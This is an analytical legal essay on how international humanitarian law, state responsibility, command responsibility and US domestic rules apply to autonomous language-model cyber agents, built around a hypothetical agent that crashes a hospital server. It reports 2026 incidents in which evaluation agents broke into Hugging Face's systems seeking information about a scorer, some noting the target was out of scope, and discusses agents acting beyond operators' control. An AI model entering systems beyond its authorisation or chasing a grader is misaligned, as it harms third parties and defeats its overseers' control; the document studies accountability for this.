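International humanitarian law governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. The main relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of the same rules as customary law. As Buchan and Tsagourias note, Stuxnet's developers were not using it in an armed conflict, so the rules on distinction and proportionality did not bind them. Other rules of international law, such as those on sovereignty and the use of force, also apply in peacetime.

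Several of the wartime rules apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary.

| Rule | Does it apply outside armed conflict? | Does it depend on an "attack"? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new weapons | Yes | No |
| Distinction | No | Mostly |
| Proportionality | No | Yes |
| Precautions | No | Mostly, but a duty of constant care covers all military operations |
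| Neutrality | No | No |
| Sovereignty | Yes | No |
| Ban on the use of force | Yes | No, but the effects must be serious |
| Command responsibility for war crimes | No | It depends on the crime |

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding account of the law by a group of experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Lawyers disagree about whether operations that only disable a computer qualify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts them as attacks, while some states require physical damage.

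Destroying the air-defence computer is an attack on either view. If the unit had only wanted to copy files from it but happened to crash a hospital's server, the operation would be an attack under the Tallinn Manual's definition only if someone could reasonably have expected damage. If no one could have, the rules on attacks would not apply to any part of the operation.

### Reviewing the agent before use

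Long before the launch, Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

States disagree about whether code counts as a weapon. One argument against is that code has no destructive force of its own, because it only gives instructions to a machine, which does the damage. The opposing argument is that those instructions can have destructive results, as when Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, suggest that Stuxnet was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon.

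The dispute over whether an agent is a weapon matters less because Article 36 also covers methods of warfare. A state that denies its agent is a weapon would still have to explain why sending it through other people's machines to destroy an air-defence system is not a new method.

The review requires reviewers to forecast the kinds of behaviour a weapon will show. They do not have to imagine every possible misuse, because governments understood the article to concern a weapon's normal, expected use. But breaking into one machine to reach another is part of an attacker agent's normal use, so its reviewers should find out whether it uses outsiders' machines, how often, and whether a technical limit can stop it.

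A review also covers only the version the reviewers examined. Buchan and Tsagourias think commanders should restrict automatic updates so that none compromises a weapon's ability to comply with the law. By the same reasoning, a state should repeat at least part of the review whenever developers retrain a policy or replace the language model behind an agent.

### Distinction

Parties to a conflict must distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and direct their operations only against military objectives. The unit aimed the agent at a military objective, but the agent's policy selected the hospital's server, so the break-in there was not a stray effect.

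The rules on attacks were written for weapons that mostly do no harm on the way to their targets. A missile can fly over a hospital without affecting it, but an agent has to take control of each machine it uses along its route. If an agent reaches an air-defence computer through a hospital's server and the server keeps working, a lawyer could argue that only the air-defence computer was attacked.

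If the server crashes, the agent's design matters more. The Protocol forbids attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An agent that reliably reaches its target but breaks fragile civilian machines on the way would meet the first requirement but might fail the second.

The principle of distinction requires exact knowledge of the final target. The unit has to identify that target before launch or, if the agent chooses targets itself, write criteria that only military targets meet. For the machines the agent enters on the way to the target, the unit needs to know what kinds they are and what the agent will do to them.

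Hospitals also have special protection. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect them, which rules out some interference that falls short of an attack. But the relevant part of the Fourth Geneva Convention covers the populations of the countries in conflict, so a hospital in a third country may have to rely mainly on its status as a civilian object and on its country's neutrality.

The intrusion could also expose the hospital to a counter-attack, because the attack would appear to the enemy's defenders to come from the hospital's address. A civilian object can become a military objective through its use, although a hospital normally keeps its protection until its users have ignored a warning. An automated counter-attack might not take this protection into account. Haataja warns that systems built to "hack back" would have to make complex legal and factual judgements, some of which nobody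 can program in advance.

### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander does not break the rule merely because the harm turns out worse than anyone could reasonably have expected.

Suppose tests show that the agent enters an outsider's server in 2% of operations, and that one in ten of these break-ins crashes the server. The chance of a crash is then 0.2% per operation. The law has no formula for weighing a small chance of serious harm, and it is unclear how likely harm must be before a commander "expects" it. If the air-defence computer is important, a reasonable commander might accept this risk. But over 500 operations, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%. The rule applies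 to each attack separately, so a series of lawful attacks could together make harm to at least one hospital likely.

The commander has to estimate how much harm the agent's unplanned steps will probably cause, without knowing where they will lead. The standard is what a reasonable person would have expected after making proper use of the available information. Failure to foresee a step is a poor defence if nobody foresaw it because nobody had tested for it.

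Better planning tools may make more harm count as foreseeable. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law at Leeds Beckett University, wrote in March 2026 that military software can now model how damage spreads through connected systems such as electricity, water and telecommunications. A unit with access to such software would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that a crashed server would affect patients.

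### Precautions

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

The hospital case is hardest to defend under this rule, because failing to look for risks can itself be the breach. Again, the planners have to anticipate a kind of step, namely that an agent rewarded for reaching its target may go through an outsider's machine. They could infer that risk from the reward, and the published tests and incidents of 2026 confirm it. If the unit could feasibly have restricted the agent to the target's network and to intermediate servers it had rented for the purpose, it would have to explain why it let the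 agent use anyone else's machines.

The duty to cancel is difficult to fulfil if the agent cannot receive messages after launch or acts faster than anyone can respond. The unit is not legally required to do the impossible, but it chose to launch an agent it could not stop. It must justify that choice of means separately, particularly if a supervised agent could have achieved the same result.

Haataja recommends rigorous testing and limits on where a tool can spread and how long it can operate, perhaps by having it erase itself. Self-erasure would shorten the time the hospital is in danger, but it could also destroy the evidence of what happened there unless the agent had first sent a log to its operators.

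### The third country's sovereignty

If the hospital's country stays out of the conflict, the law of neutrality prohibits the warring parties from violating its territory. Lawyers disagree about whether merely sending data across a neutral country's public internet is a violation, but taking over a server there is harder to defend.

Sovereignty is a broader protection that also applies in peacetime. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, Schmitt (2020) considers it the rule that hostile state cyber operations are most likely to violate. A state can violate it by causing certain effects on another state's territory, whether the affected machines are government or privately owned. It makes no legal difference whether an autonomous system caused those effects.

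States disagree mainly over which effects breach sovereignty. France's very broad position suggests that any unauthorised penetration of its systems is a breach, so the intrusion alone would be enough if the hospital were French. New Zealand does not treat every unauthorised intrusion as a breach. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, although it accepts that the operation might break other rules. Most other states with a published position treat sovereignty as a rule, according to Haataja, and most agree that physical damage or harm to people would violate it. Schmitt adds that, on the prevailing view, permanently disabling a system would too.

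Sovereignty also protects functions that only a state may perform or authorise, and interfering with them can be a breach even if it causes no damage. Ordinary hospital care is probably not such a function, since private hospitals provide it too. But Schmitt treats dealing with a pandemic as a governmental function, so the result could be different if the server supported a national pandemic response.

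The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that an operation can violate another state's sovereignty even if the state behind it did not intend the consequences. On this view, to establish a violation, the hospital's country would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular step, or even steps of that kind.

Unlawful intervention, by contrast, requires an intention to coerce another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. The attacking state had no such intention towards the hospital's country.

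More seriously, the patient's death may mean that the attacking state used force against a country it had no quarrel with. Many states judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its scale and effects, and Haataja concludes that unintended effects can qualify. Even so, that country would not automatically be entitled to respond with force. Self-defence requires an "armed attack", which most states say must be more serious than other uses of force. The response must also be necessary and proportionate, and necessity would be difficult to show after a single accident that had already ended.

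### State responsibility

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations under international law. Attribution is straightforward for military operations because the armed forces are an organ of the state. Schmitt states that a military unit's operation is attributable to its state even if the unit did not anticipate the consequences and could not reasonably have done so.

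Marques points out that states are also responsible when their organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule would matter if the unit had launched the agent without permission. The agent's detour can be attributed to the state without it, because the agent is a tool, not an official, and the unit acted for the state by launching it. Schmitt and Haataja both reject the idea that such software is a separate actor in law.

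The attacking state might plead *force majeure*, which can excuse a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. The unit did at least one of these, and probably both, when it launched an agent to find its own route.

Marques proposes judging responsibility by whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed its system. The state would then be responsible for harm from well-known problems, such as an enemy corrupting the data that an AI system learns from. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might relieve it of responsibility. Marques presents the proposal as a way to preserve accountability, but on sovereignty it is more lenient than the position Haataja describes, under which even an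 unforeseeable effect can be a breach.

Haataja argues that autonomous tools add complexity and risk but raise no new core legal issues. Haataja tests this with a hypothetical "AI Stuxnet" that works out its own way to disrupt Iran's centrifuges. If it had the same effects as the real Stuxnet, the legal conclusions would be the same. If it behaved unpredictably and did damage in another country, the state that launched it would still be responsible.

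Haataja's claim is convincing for the rules on sovereignty, intervention, the use of force and self-defence, which depend on effects, but it does not extend to the law of targeting. Under that law, proportionality and precautions depend on what people could expect and prevent. An agent that chooses its own steps therefore changes the evidence that the unit needs before it can lawfully attack, though the rules themselves need not change.

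The hospital's country would still have to find out who was responsible. Autonomy can make this harder, as Schmitt acknowledges, though it does not change the legal test for attribution. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its systems partly because OpenAI contacted it, and a military unit would be unlikely to contact its victim.

### Command responsibility under the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes individuals, rather than states, criminally liable for war crimes, usually only if they acted with intent and knowledge. The commander in the hospital case neither wanted the agent to enter the server nor knew that it would. Buchan and Tsagourias note, citing the court's *Lubanga* judgment, that recklessness is not enough. They therefore turn to Article 28, which makes military commanders responsible for some crimes committed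 by their forces.

A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation;
- the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control.

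Buchan and Tsagourias treat the weapon itself as the commander's subordinate. A commander has effective control if they have a real ability to direct, limit, monitor or stop it. Effective control may be in doubt if the weapon works too fast to supervise or operates inside a network the commander cannot reach.

Buchan and Tsagourias also exclude a *rogue* weapon, which pursues a goal of its own outside the framework of command. The agent in the hospital case is not rogue in this sense, because it pursued its assigned goal, though by an unexpected route. They consider a weapon to be within its command if it carries out an order differently because it processes information differently.

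The distinction would be harder to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them exercises to solve, and they went looking for information about a scorer. Lawyers might disagree about whether this was a new goal or a forbidden way of pursuing the original one. The exception is also awkward because a commander may be less likely to be liable the further a weapon strays from its orders.

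Proving what the commander knew can also be difficult. If the agent reported that it was about to attack a civilian network and then did so, a court could infer that the commander knew. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, it could not infer this from reports that were incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. Reports could realistically be that large, since no one person could have read the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident in full. Even a clear report might arrive too late if the agent attacked almost immediately afterwards.

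Article 28 covers commanders who should have known as well as those who knew. Buchan and Tsagourias interpret "should have known" as a standard of negligence. If the article required actual knowledge, commanders would have an incentive to keep reports unreadable. Commanders have to learn what their weapons can and cannot do, seek out information and question the weapons' reports. They cannot plead a lack of technical expertise. Warnings from journalists or security companies also count as notice. Since the UK's AI Security Institute published its results in 2026, a commander using a similar language-model agent could hardly claim not to know that such agents sometimes attack outsiders.

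Buchan and Tsagourias accept that no commander can know every condition a highly autonomous weapon will meet or every way it might respond. But they add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that is untested, uncontrollable in its environment or impossible to predict reliably.

### Blame for the decision to launch

That last condition largely shifts blame to the decision to launch. A commander who launches the agent after testing it only on networks that contain no outsiders may be negligent even if nothing could have stopped the agent later. Another commander might test it on varied networks, restrict it to approved addresses and check the list, yet miss a hospital's server listed through a clerical error that no reasonable check would have caught. Buchan and Tsagourias would excuse the second commander, as they would anyone whose assessment was reasonable in the circumstances.

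It makes sense to place the blame on decisions made before the launch, when people can still choose the tests, the limits and the target, because they may have no control afterwards.

However, "reliably predict" needs a narrow reading. Buchan and Tsagourias require commanders to understand a weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law, and they accept elsewhere that commanders need not predict every aspect of its behaviour. If commanders had to predict each step, none could reasonably use a learned agent on an unfamiliar network. In the hospital case, the requirement would mean reliable limits on the kinds of machine the agent enters and the harm it does there.

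Article 28 is also hard to apply to a general risk, because it concerns crimes that subordinates are committing or about to commit. A commander who knows that an agent enters outsiders' servers in 2% of operations does not know that it is about to enter one. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that it may be enough to know that an outdated weapon is "prone (or at least more likely)" to commit criminal acts. That would make liability easier to establish, but it comes close to punishing recklessness, which the court does not accept as a basis for direct liability.

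The commander's duties continue after the launch. If the agent crashes the hospital's server because of a design flaw, the commander must have the flaw fixed and withdraw the agent until it is safe to use. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who cannot reach a dangerous weapon inside an enemy network may have to warn the enemy about it. The case for warning a hospital is at least as strong, though a warning would reveal the operation.

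One proposal would extend these duties to a commander who takes over later and learns of an earlier crime. International courts have so far rejected liability for a predecessor's failures. This matters for software, whose effects may come to light months later, when someone else is in charge.

### Is a weapon a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias base their argument on an analogy between weapons and soldiers. Many of the signs of control that courts look for, such as the power to issue orders or withdraw forces, apply to both.

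Some parts of a commander's responsibility for soldiers do not carry over to agents. A commander cannot discipline an agent in any ordinary sense, and the agent has no duty to refuse an unlawful order. Commanders answer for soldiers partly because soldiers are people with wills of their own, whom commanders did not build and cannot fully control. The forces that deploy an agent, however, can choose its limits in detail. This suggests holding them to the stricter standards for choosing and using a weapon rather than those for supervising a person.

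The analogy also affects what a prosecutor has to prove. If the agent is a tool, as Haataja and Schmitt maintain, the commander is its user, and the prosecutor normally has to prove intent and knowledge. If the agent is a subordinate, negligence may be enough. A defence lawyer would object that Article 28 refers to "forces", which ordinarily means people, and would argue for restraint similar to that in Article 22, which forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

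The most serious problem is that command responsibility requires an underlying crime. If a human operator had gone through the hospital's server and crashed it by mistake, this would probably not be the war crime of intentionally attacking a hospital, so the commander would have had no such crime to prevent. Replacing the operator with software should not turn the same accident into a crime.

One of Buchan and Tsagourias's two answers is that a weapon can itself have the necessary intent or knowledge, because it can register a situation and the consequences of an action. This argument is weak when applied to a small neural policy, which converts inputs into action scores and may contain no representation of a hospital or a patient.

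They prefer the other answer, that a wrongful act is enough even if the subordinate has no guilty mind. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians but lacks the required mental state because of a mental impairment. That comparison may work for an agent that directly targets a civilian network, but it is less helpful when an agent damages a server by accident, because the war crime consists of directing an attack at a protected object. A commander who ignored repeated warnings might deserve punishment in either case, but an offence of negligently deploying a dangerous weapon would describe the wrong more accurately.

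### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the *responsibility gap* in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control and foresee. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee or control everything it does. The machine is not a moral agent, so blaming or punishing it makes no sense. Some of the harm it causes is therefore nobody's responsibility.

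*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

Critics deny that AI leaves a legal vacuum. Haataja emphasises that people program these tools, decide to use them and must ensure that their use is lawful. Marques points to effects, causation and foreseeability, which a court can assess without knowing what happened inside the system. Both arguments work well against the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense, because the state remains responsible for breaching the third country's sovereignty.

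Control also depends less on predicting individual steps than the argument implies. Someone who releases an untrained guard dog in a crowded park is to blame if it bites a person, even though they could not predict whom it would bite. Similarly, a unit that knows its agent uses outsiders' machines can be to blame for the hospital's losses even if it did not foresee that this particular hospital would be affected.

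A narrower gap remains in criminal law. A careful commander may launch a well-tested agent that still kills a patient, without anyone having committed a crime. Attacks carried out by people can end the same way. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew and commanders mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime. In such cases, a state can still pay compensation and correct its procedures.

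The gap is more troubling when several people are each slightly careless. One team writes a reward that ignores third parties, another chooses training networks that contain no third parties, and a commander trusts both teams' work. Buchan and Tsagourias would hold a programmer responsible as a commander only in exceptional circumstances, and they exclude manufacturers and developers from command responsibility, though these might be liable under domestic law. An international prosecutor could find that the combined faults caused a death but that no one person's fault met the required standard.

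### Negotiations at the United Nations

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. A group of government experts produced "elements for an instrument" before the convention's review conference in November 2026, and Human Rights Watch wanted governments to use these elements in a year of treaty negotiations.

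Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any one of them could block it.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and can recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an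 Associated Press story.

News reports differ on what the countries agreed to do. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, describes the outcome as formal negotiations. The Associated Press describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord, and the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Associated Press's more cautious description fits the mandate better.

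Even a strong treaty might not cover the agent that entered the hospital's server. Liivoja and Väljataga observed in 2021 that the talks on autonomous weapons had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. Participants in separate UN talks on cyber security had noted that autonomy could make technology less predictable, but had not treated it as changing the basic legal questions. The US directive on autonomous weapons also excludes cyber systems. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data, which fits a drone better than a program moving between servers.

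According to ABC Color, the ICRC argued that the behaviour of AI systems in 2026 had shown that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. If the experts adopt the first ban, they will have to define "unpredictable". If they define it by whether each step can be predicted, the ban would cover almost any learned agent, and many scripted ones, on an unfamiliar network. A definition based on effects would allow an agent to choose its own route if its users could reliably limit the harm it did along the way.

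## Accountability within a state

People who approve an offensive cyber operation may face questions about it at home, from a minister, a legislative committee or a judge. They rarely have to defend it before an international court. The same is true of companies whose agents break into someone else's systems.

### Who approves an operation

In the United States, a classified order called National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 sets out how officials approve offensive cyber operations. Deeks (2020) points out in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that Congress had to struggle for months to see it.

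Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, also describes a 2018 statute that approves some operations in advance. If the president and the defence secretary determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a systematic campaign of cyber attacks on the United States, they may have Cyber Command take "appropriate and proportional action" abroad to disrupt it. Officials have to identify the attacker first, so the statute gives little support to an agent that automatically strikes back at any attacker.

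In Britain, the government can use military force under the royal prerogative, which lets ministers act without a vote in Parliament. Since 2011 the government has accepted that the House of Commons should normally debate a deployment beforehand. Parliament voted down military action in Syria in 2013, but in 2018 the government carried out limited air strikes there without consulting Parliament. Deeks thinks most highly autonomous cyber operations would fall outside this convention, which seems to cover only planned, offensive deployments of forces. Germany's parliament has stronger powers and must approve any non-defensive deployment abroad in advance, except in an emergency, but a state can carry out a cyber attack without sending soldiers abroad.

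The executive therefore usually decides alone. In the United States, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of what a commander learns about the tool. This public instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, took effect on 15 July. It covers cyber weapons and the tools that support them, including code that uses machine learning to decide how to attack. Before a commander uses such a tool, testers assess it against more than 20 considerations, such as its reliability, how easily the enemy could detect it, and whether someone else could take it over. They also estimate collateral damage and document the conditions in which the tool would fail.

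The results are supposed to give the commander a measurable degree of confidence that the tool "performs as designed". This standard suits a script better than a learned policy, because nobody designs the route a learned policy takes. The commander of an attacker agent would need to know how often it entered outsiders' machines in testing, and whether the test network contained any. The instruction could cover this under collateral damage but does not specifically require it. The detailed standards are in a separate guidebook.

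In an emergency, commanders can waive some of the tests, but never all. If they are acting under Cyber Command's authority, its commander must agree. The request must explain the urgency, describe the tool and any earlier testing, assess the risk of using it untested, and include a legal review. Testers must complete the missing tests later. An approver could therefore launch an agent before anyone had estimated its collateral damage, but there would be a record of that choice.

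Two of the instruction's exclusions could matter for learned agents. The instruction does not cover unmodified, publicly available software, so a unit that used a downloaded attack framework such as ARTEX unchanged might not have to test it. It also does not cover tactics, including the use of functions already built into the target's machines. An agent chooses its own tactics instead of leaving them to a person, as an ordinary tool does, so officials have to decide whether to treat its choices as tactics or as decision logic, which the instruction does cover. Decision logic is the better description, because otherwise testers could ignore the behaviour that is hardest to anticipate.

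### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, but it does not apply to cyber tools. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. If later changes to the algorithms, missions or targets go beyond what those officials approved, the weapon must go through the approval process again.

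The directive expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) repeated in March. Several of the directive's other requirements would nonetheless suit an attacker agent well. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask its operator for more input. The technology must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must also be able to audit and explain it.

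The policy may have changed since. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and it is not clear whether a new version has kept the exclusion.

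The testing instruction fills part of this gap by requiring testers to examine a cyber tool before use and keep the results. But it does not require senior officials to approve each autonomous tool, and it has no rule about human judgement. Under these two documents, a ground robot that picks its own targets needs approval from senior Pentagon officials, while a program that could shut down a power grid needs only testing and a commander's decision, though the classified approval process may be stricter.

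The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader than the directive and apply to its "AI capabilities" in general. They require auditable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they are too general to determine what an agent must log or who must approve its launch.

American doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision of the rules for choosing military targets that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The public cannot read the current version, so this assurance is hard to check. The doctrine does not deal specifically with cyber operations.

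### How autonomy could weaken legislative control

Legislatures can influence the use of force by authorising it beforehand, approving or condemning it afterwards, controlling funding, and holding inquiries. To do any of this well, they need information, enough expertise to understand it, and time. Deeks argues that autonomous cyber tools reduce all three.

Deeks borrows a definition of autonomy from Tim McFarland, another legal scholar, who says people are more likely to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact sequence of steps it will take. Deeks also counts Stuxnet, a scripted program, as having considerable autonomy. Much of the argument is therefore about speed and lack of supervision, and would also apply to tools that do not use machine learning.

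An agent that defends a military network by counterattacking could escalate a conflict and bring its country close to war without the legislature, or even the government, having decided on it. If the original attackers routed their traffic through a server in a third country, the agent might damage that server, and the third country, which had nothing to do with the attack, may then retaliate. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, worried that an automatic counterattack might accidentally cause an airliner to crash. Two countries' systems might also react to each other in ways neither side intended, much as trading algorithms have occasionally caused sudden stock market crashes.

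Legislators may not know that the tool exists, because budgets do not always describe weapons in detail. If they do know, they may not understand it. Deeks gives the example of the National Security Agency's mass collection of telephone records. Documents declassified in 2013 showed that parts of the agency had no shared understanding of how the system worked, and that the agency had unintentionally misinformed the court supervising it. A committee would probably understand such a system no better than the agency's own staff did. Some committees also have very few resources; in 2004 the budget of Hungary's defence committee was €4,000.

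A state may have no time to consult anyone about a particular operation, because speed is a major reason for using an autonomous tool. Most constitutions that require prior approval make an exception for emergencies. The US executive also believes it needs Congress's permission only for something close to a full-scale war, measured partly by the number of troops involved, and a cyber operation may involve none.

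Finding out afterwards what happened is also harder. Journalists have no battlefield to visit, and a committee would need specialists to reconstruct the agent's actions and explain them in plain language. As of 2020, US law required the military to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain cyber operations. The requirement covered operations outside existing hostilities that officials had judged to have a medium or high probability of causing collateral effects, being detected or provoking political retaliation. Deeks warns that a conflict could escalate a great deal in 48 hours, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through several of its systems in less than 13 hours.

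This rule has another weakness when the tool is a learned agent. Whether Congress receives a report depends on the officials' own forecast of collateral effects. If they tested the agent only on networks without third parties, they may sincerely judge the chance of such effects to be low, and Congress may hear nothing about the operations in which they were most likely to be wrong. A duty to report any access outside the authorised scope, whatever officials had expected, would remove this dependence on their forecast.

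Deeks thinks autonomy could also shift power within the executive, from diplomats and lawyers to the military and its computer scientists. But it might have the opposite effect, because developers have to build many limits into an agent before launch, and other departments could influence what those limits are. A foreign ministry lawyer can hardly supervise thousands of actions taken in a few minutes, but could help decide in advance which countries' networks an agent must avoid.

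Deeks proposes several remedies:

- Legislatures should hire technical staff, train existing staff in machine learning, and ask to watch the military test its tools.
- They could create committees on cyber security, or a commission of independent experts with security clearances.
- In the United States, the 48-hour reports should go to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees too, and should cover sensitive operations against any country.
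- Legislation could specify where and against whom the military may use autonomous tools, and what foreseeable effects are acceptable. It could also require reversible effects, built-in limits on escalation, and explainable software.

The requirement for explainable software is the weakest of these. Existing methods only partially explain a neural policy, so a strict law would ban such policies and a loose one would let the military comply with an unreliable explanation. Limits on targets and effects are easier to test. McFarland suggests that a cyber weapon should find targets by itself but need a person's approval before attacking them. This is also practical, provided that every machine along the way counts as a target.

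One objection is that legislatures already see little of the cyber operations that people conduct. Deeks accepts much of this. Congress struggled to see the approval rules for reasons unrelated to autonomous agents, and small, secret operations attracted little scrutiny before machine learning. The objection is convincing about advance approval, because using an agent does not remove a vote that the legislature never held.

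It is less convincing about oversight afterwards. A committee can call human operators to a closed hearing and ask why they went through a particular server, whereas an agent's operators may not know why it did so. But people who launch an agent have to set its limits beforehand, and a committee with access to those limits and the test results might learn more than it could from a human team that improvised. Deeks makes the related point that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a human decision-maker. Whether autonomy makes oversight worse may depend mostly on whether the executive keeps these records and shares them.

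### Why an unforeseen step makes intent hard to prove

The 2026 incidents involved companies, so they raised questions of ordinary criminal and civil law. The main US law against hacking, the 40-year-old Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. To convict anyone else of breaking into a computer, prosecutors must prove that the access was unauthorised and that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally.

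Lack of authorisation would be the easier element to prove in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could permit its agents to attack a test target, but only Hugging Face could permit anyone to enter its production servers.

Intent is much harder to prove. AI systems are not legal persons, so prosecutors would need to show what people at the company knew or intended, and those people cannot have intended a step that none of them foresaw. Some of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their scope, which would be damaging evidence against a human hacker. But Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, says in *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to its company. He sees no indication that the companies told their agents to enter other networks.

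Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The hacking law makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

They might instead argue *wilful blindness*, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. A law-firm advisory on Mondaq cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which required the defendant to have believed that the fact was highly probable and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough. A developer that switched off its monitoring because it expected to see break-ins might meet this test, but one that failed to connect several alerts probably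 would not.

A company that learns after launch that its agent is inside someone else's system, and lets it continue, can also no longer call the access unforeseen. This helps explain the most relevant court decision so far, in a civil case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, used login details supplied by customers to enter their password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon says it expressly withdrew permission, but the access continued. The court granted a preliminary injunction because it found Amazon likely to win on some of its claims, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

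The court applied the existing hacking law to autonomous software and did not need to find that a person had directed each access. But Perplexity knew how its product worked and that Amazon objected, so the decision gives weaker support to a claim against a developer that did not know where its agents were. As of mid-2026, according to the advisory, no court had considered criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by an AI agent.

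### Negligence and what the developer knew

A victim can sue for negligence without showing that anyone meant to cause harm. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused the damage through that failure. The developer need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, as long as harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares this to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked without intending any particular attack but knowing what the tiger could do.

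One well-known American test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that pausing an evaluation would cost a developer $200,000, and that a break-in at an outside company would cause losses of $5 million. If the developer should have put the chance of a break-in at 10%, the expected loss was $500,000 and it was careless not to pause. If 1% was a reasonable estimate, the expected loss was $50,000, less than the cost of pausing, and carrying on was defensible. The case depends on what the developer's staff knew, or should have found out, when they decided.

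In the Hugging Face case, a claimant would probably begin with OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI could reply that it fixed the known flaw before restarting its evaluations in July, and that senior staff did not know how much the agents were communicating. A court would have to decide whether those precautions were reasonable given what the company had seen. The same defence would be weaker in later incidents, because every developer can now read about this one.

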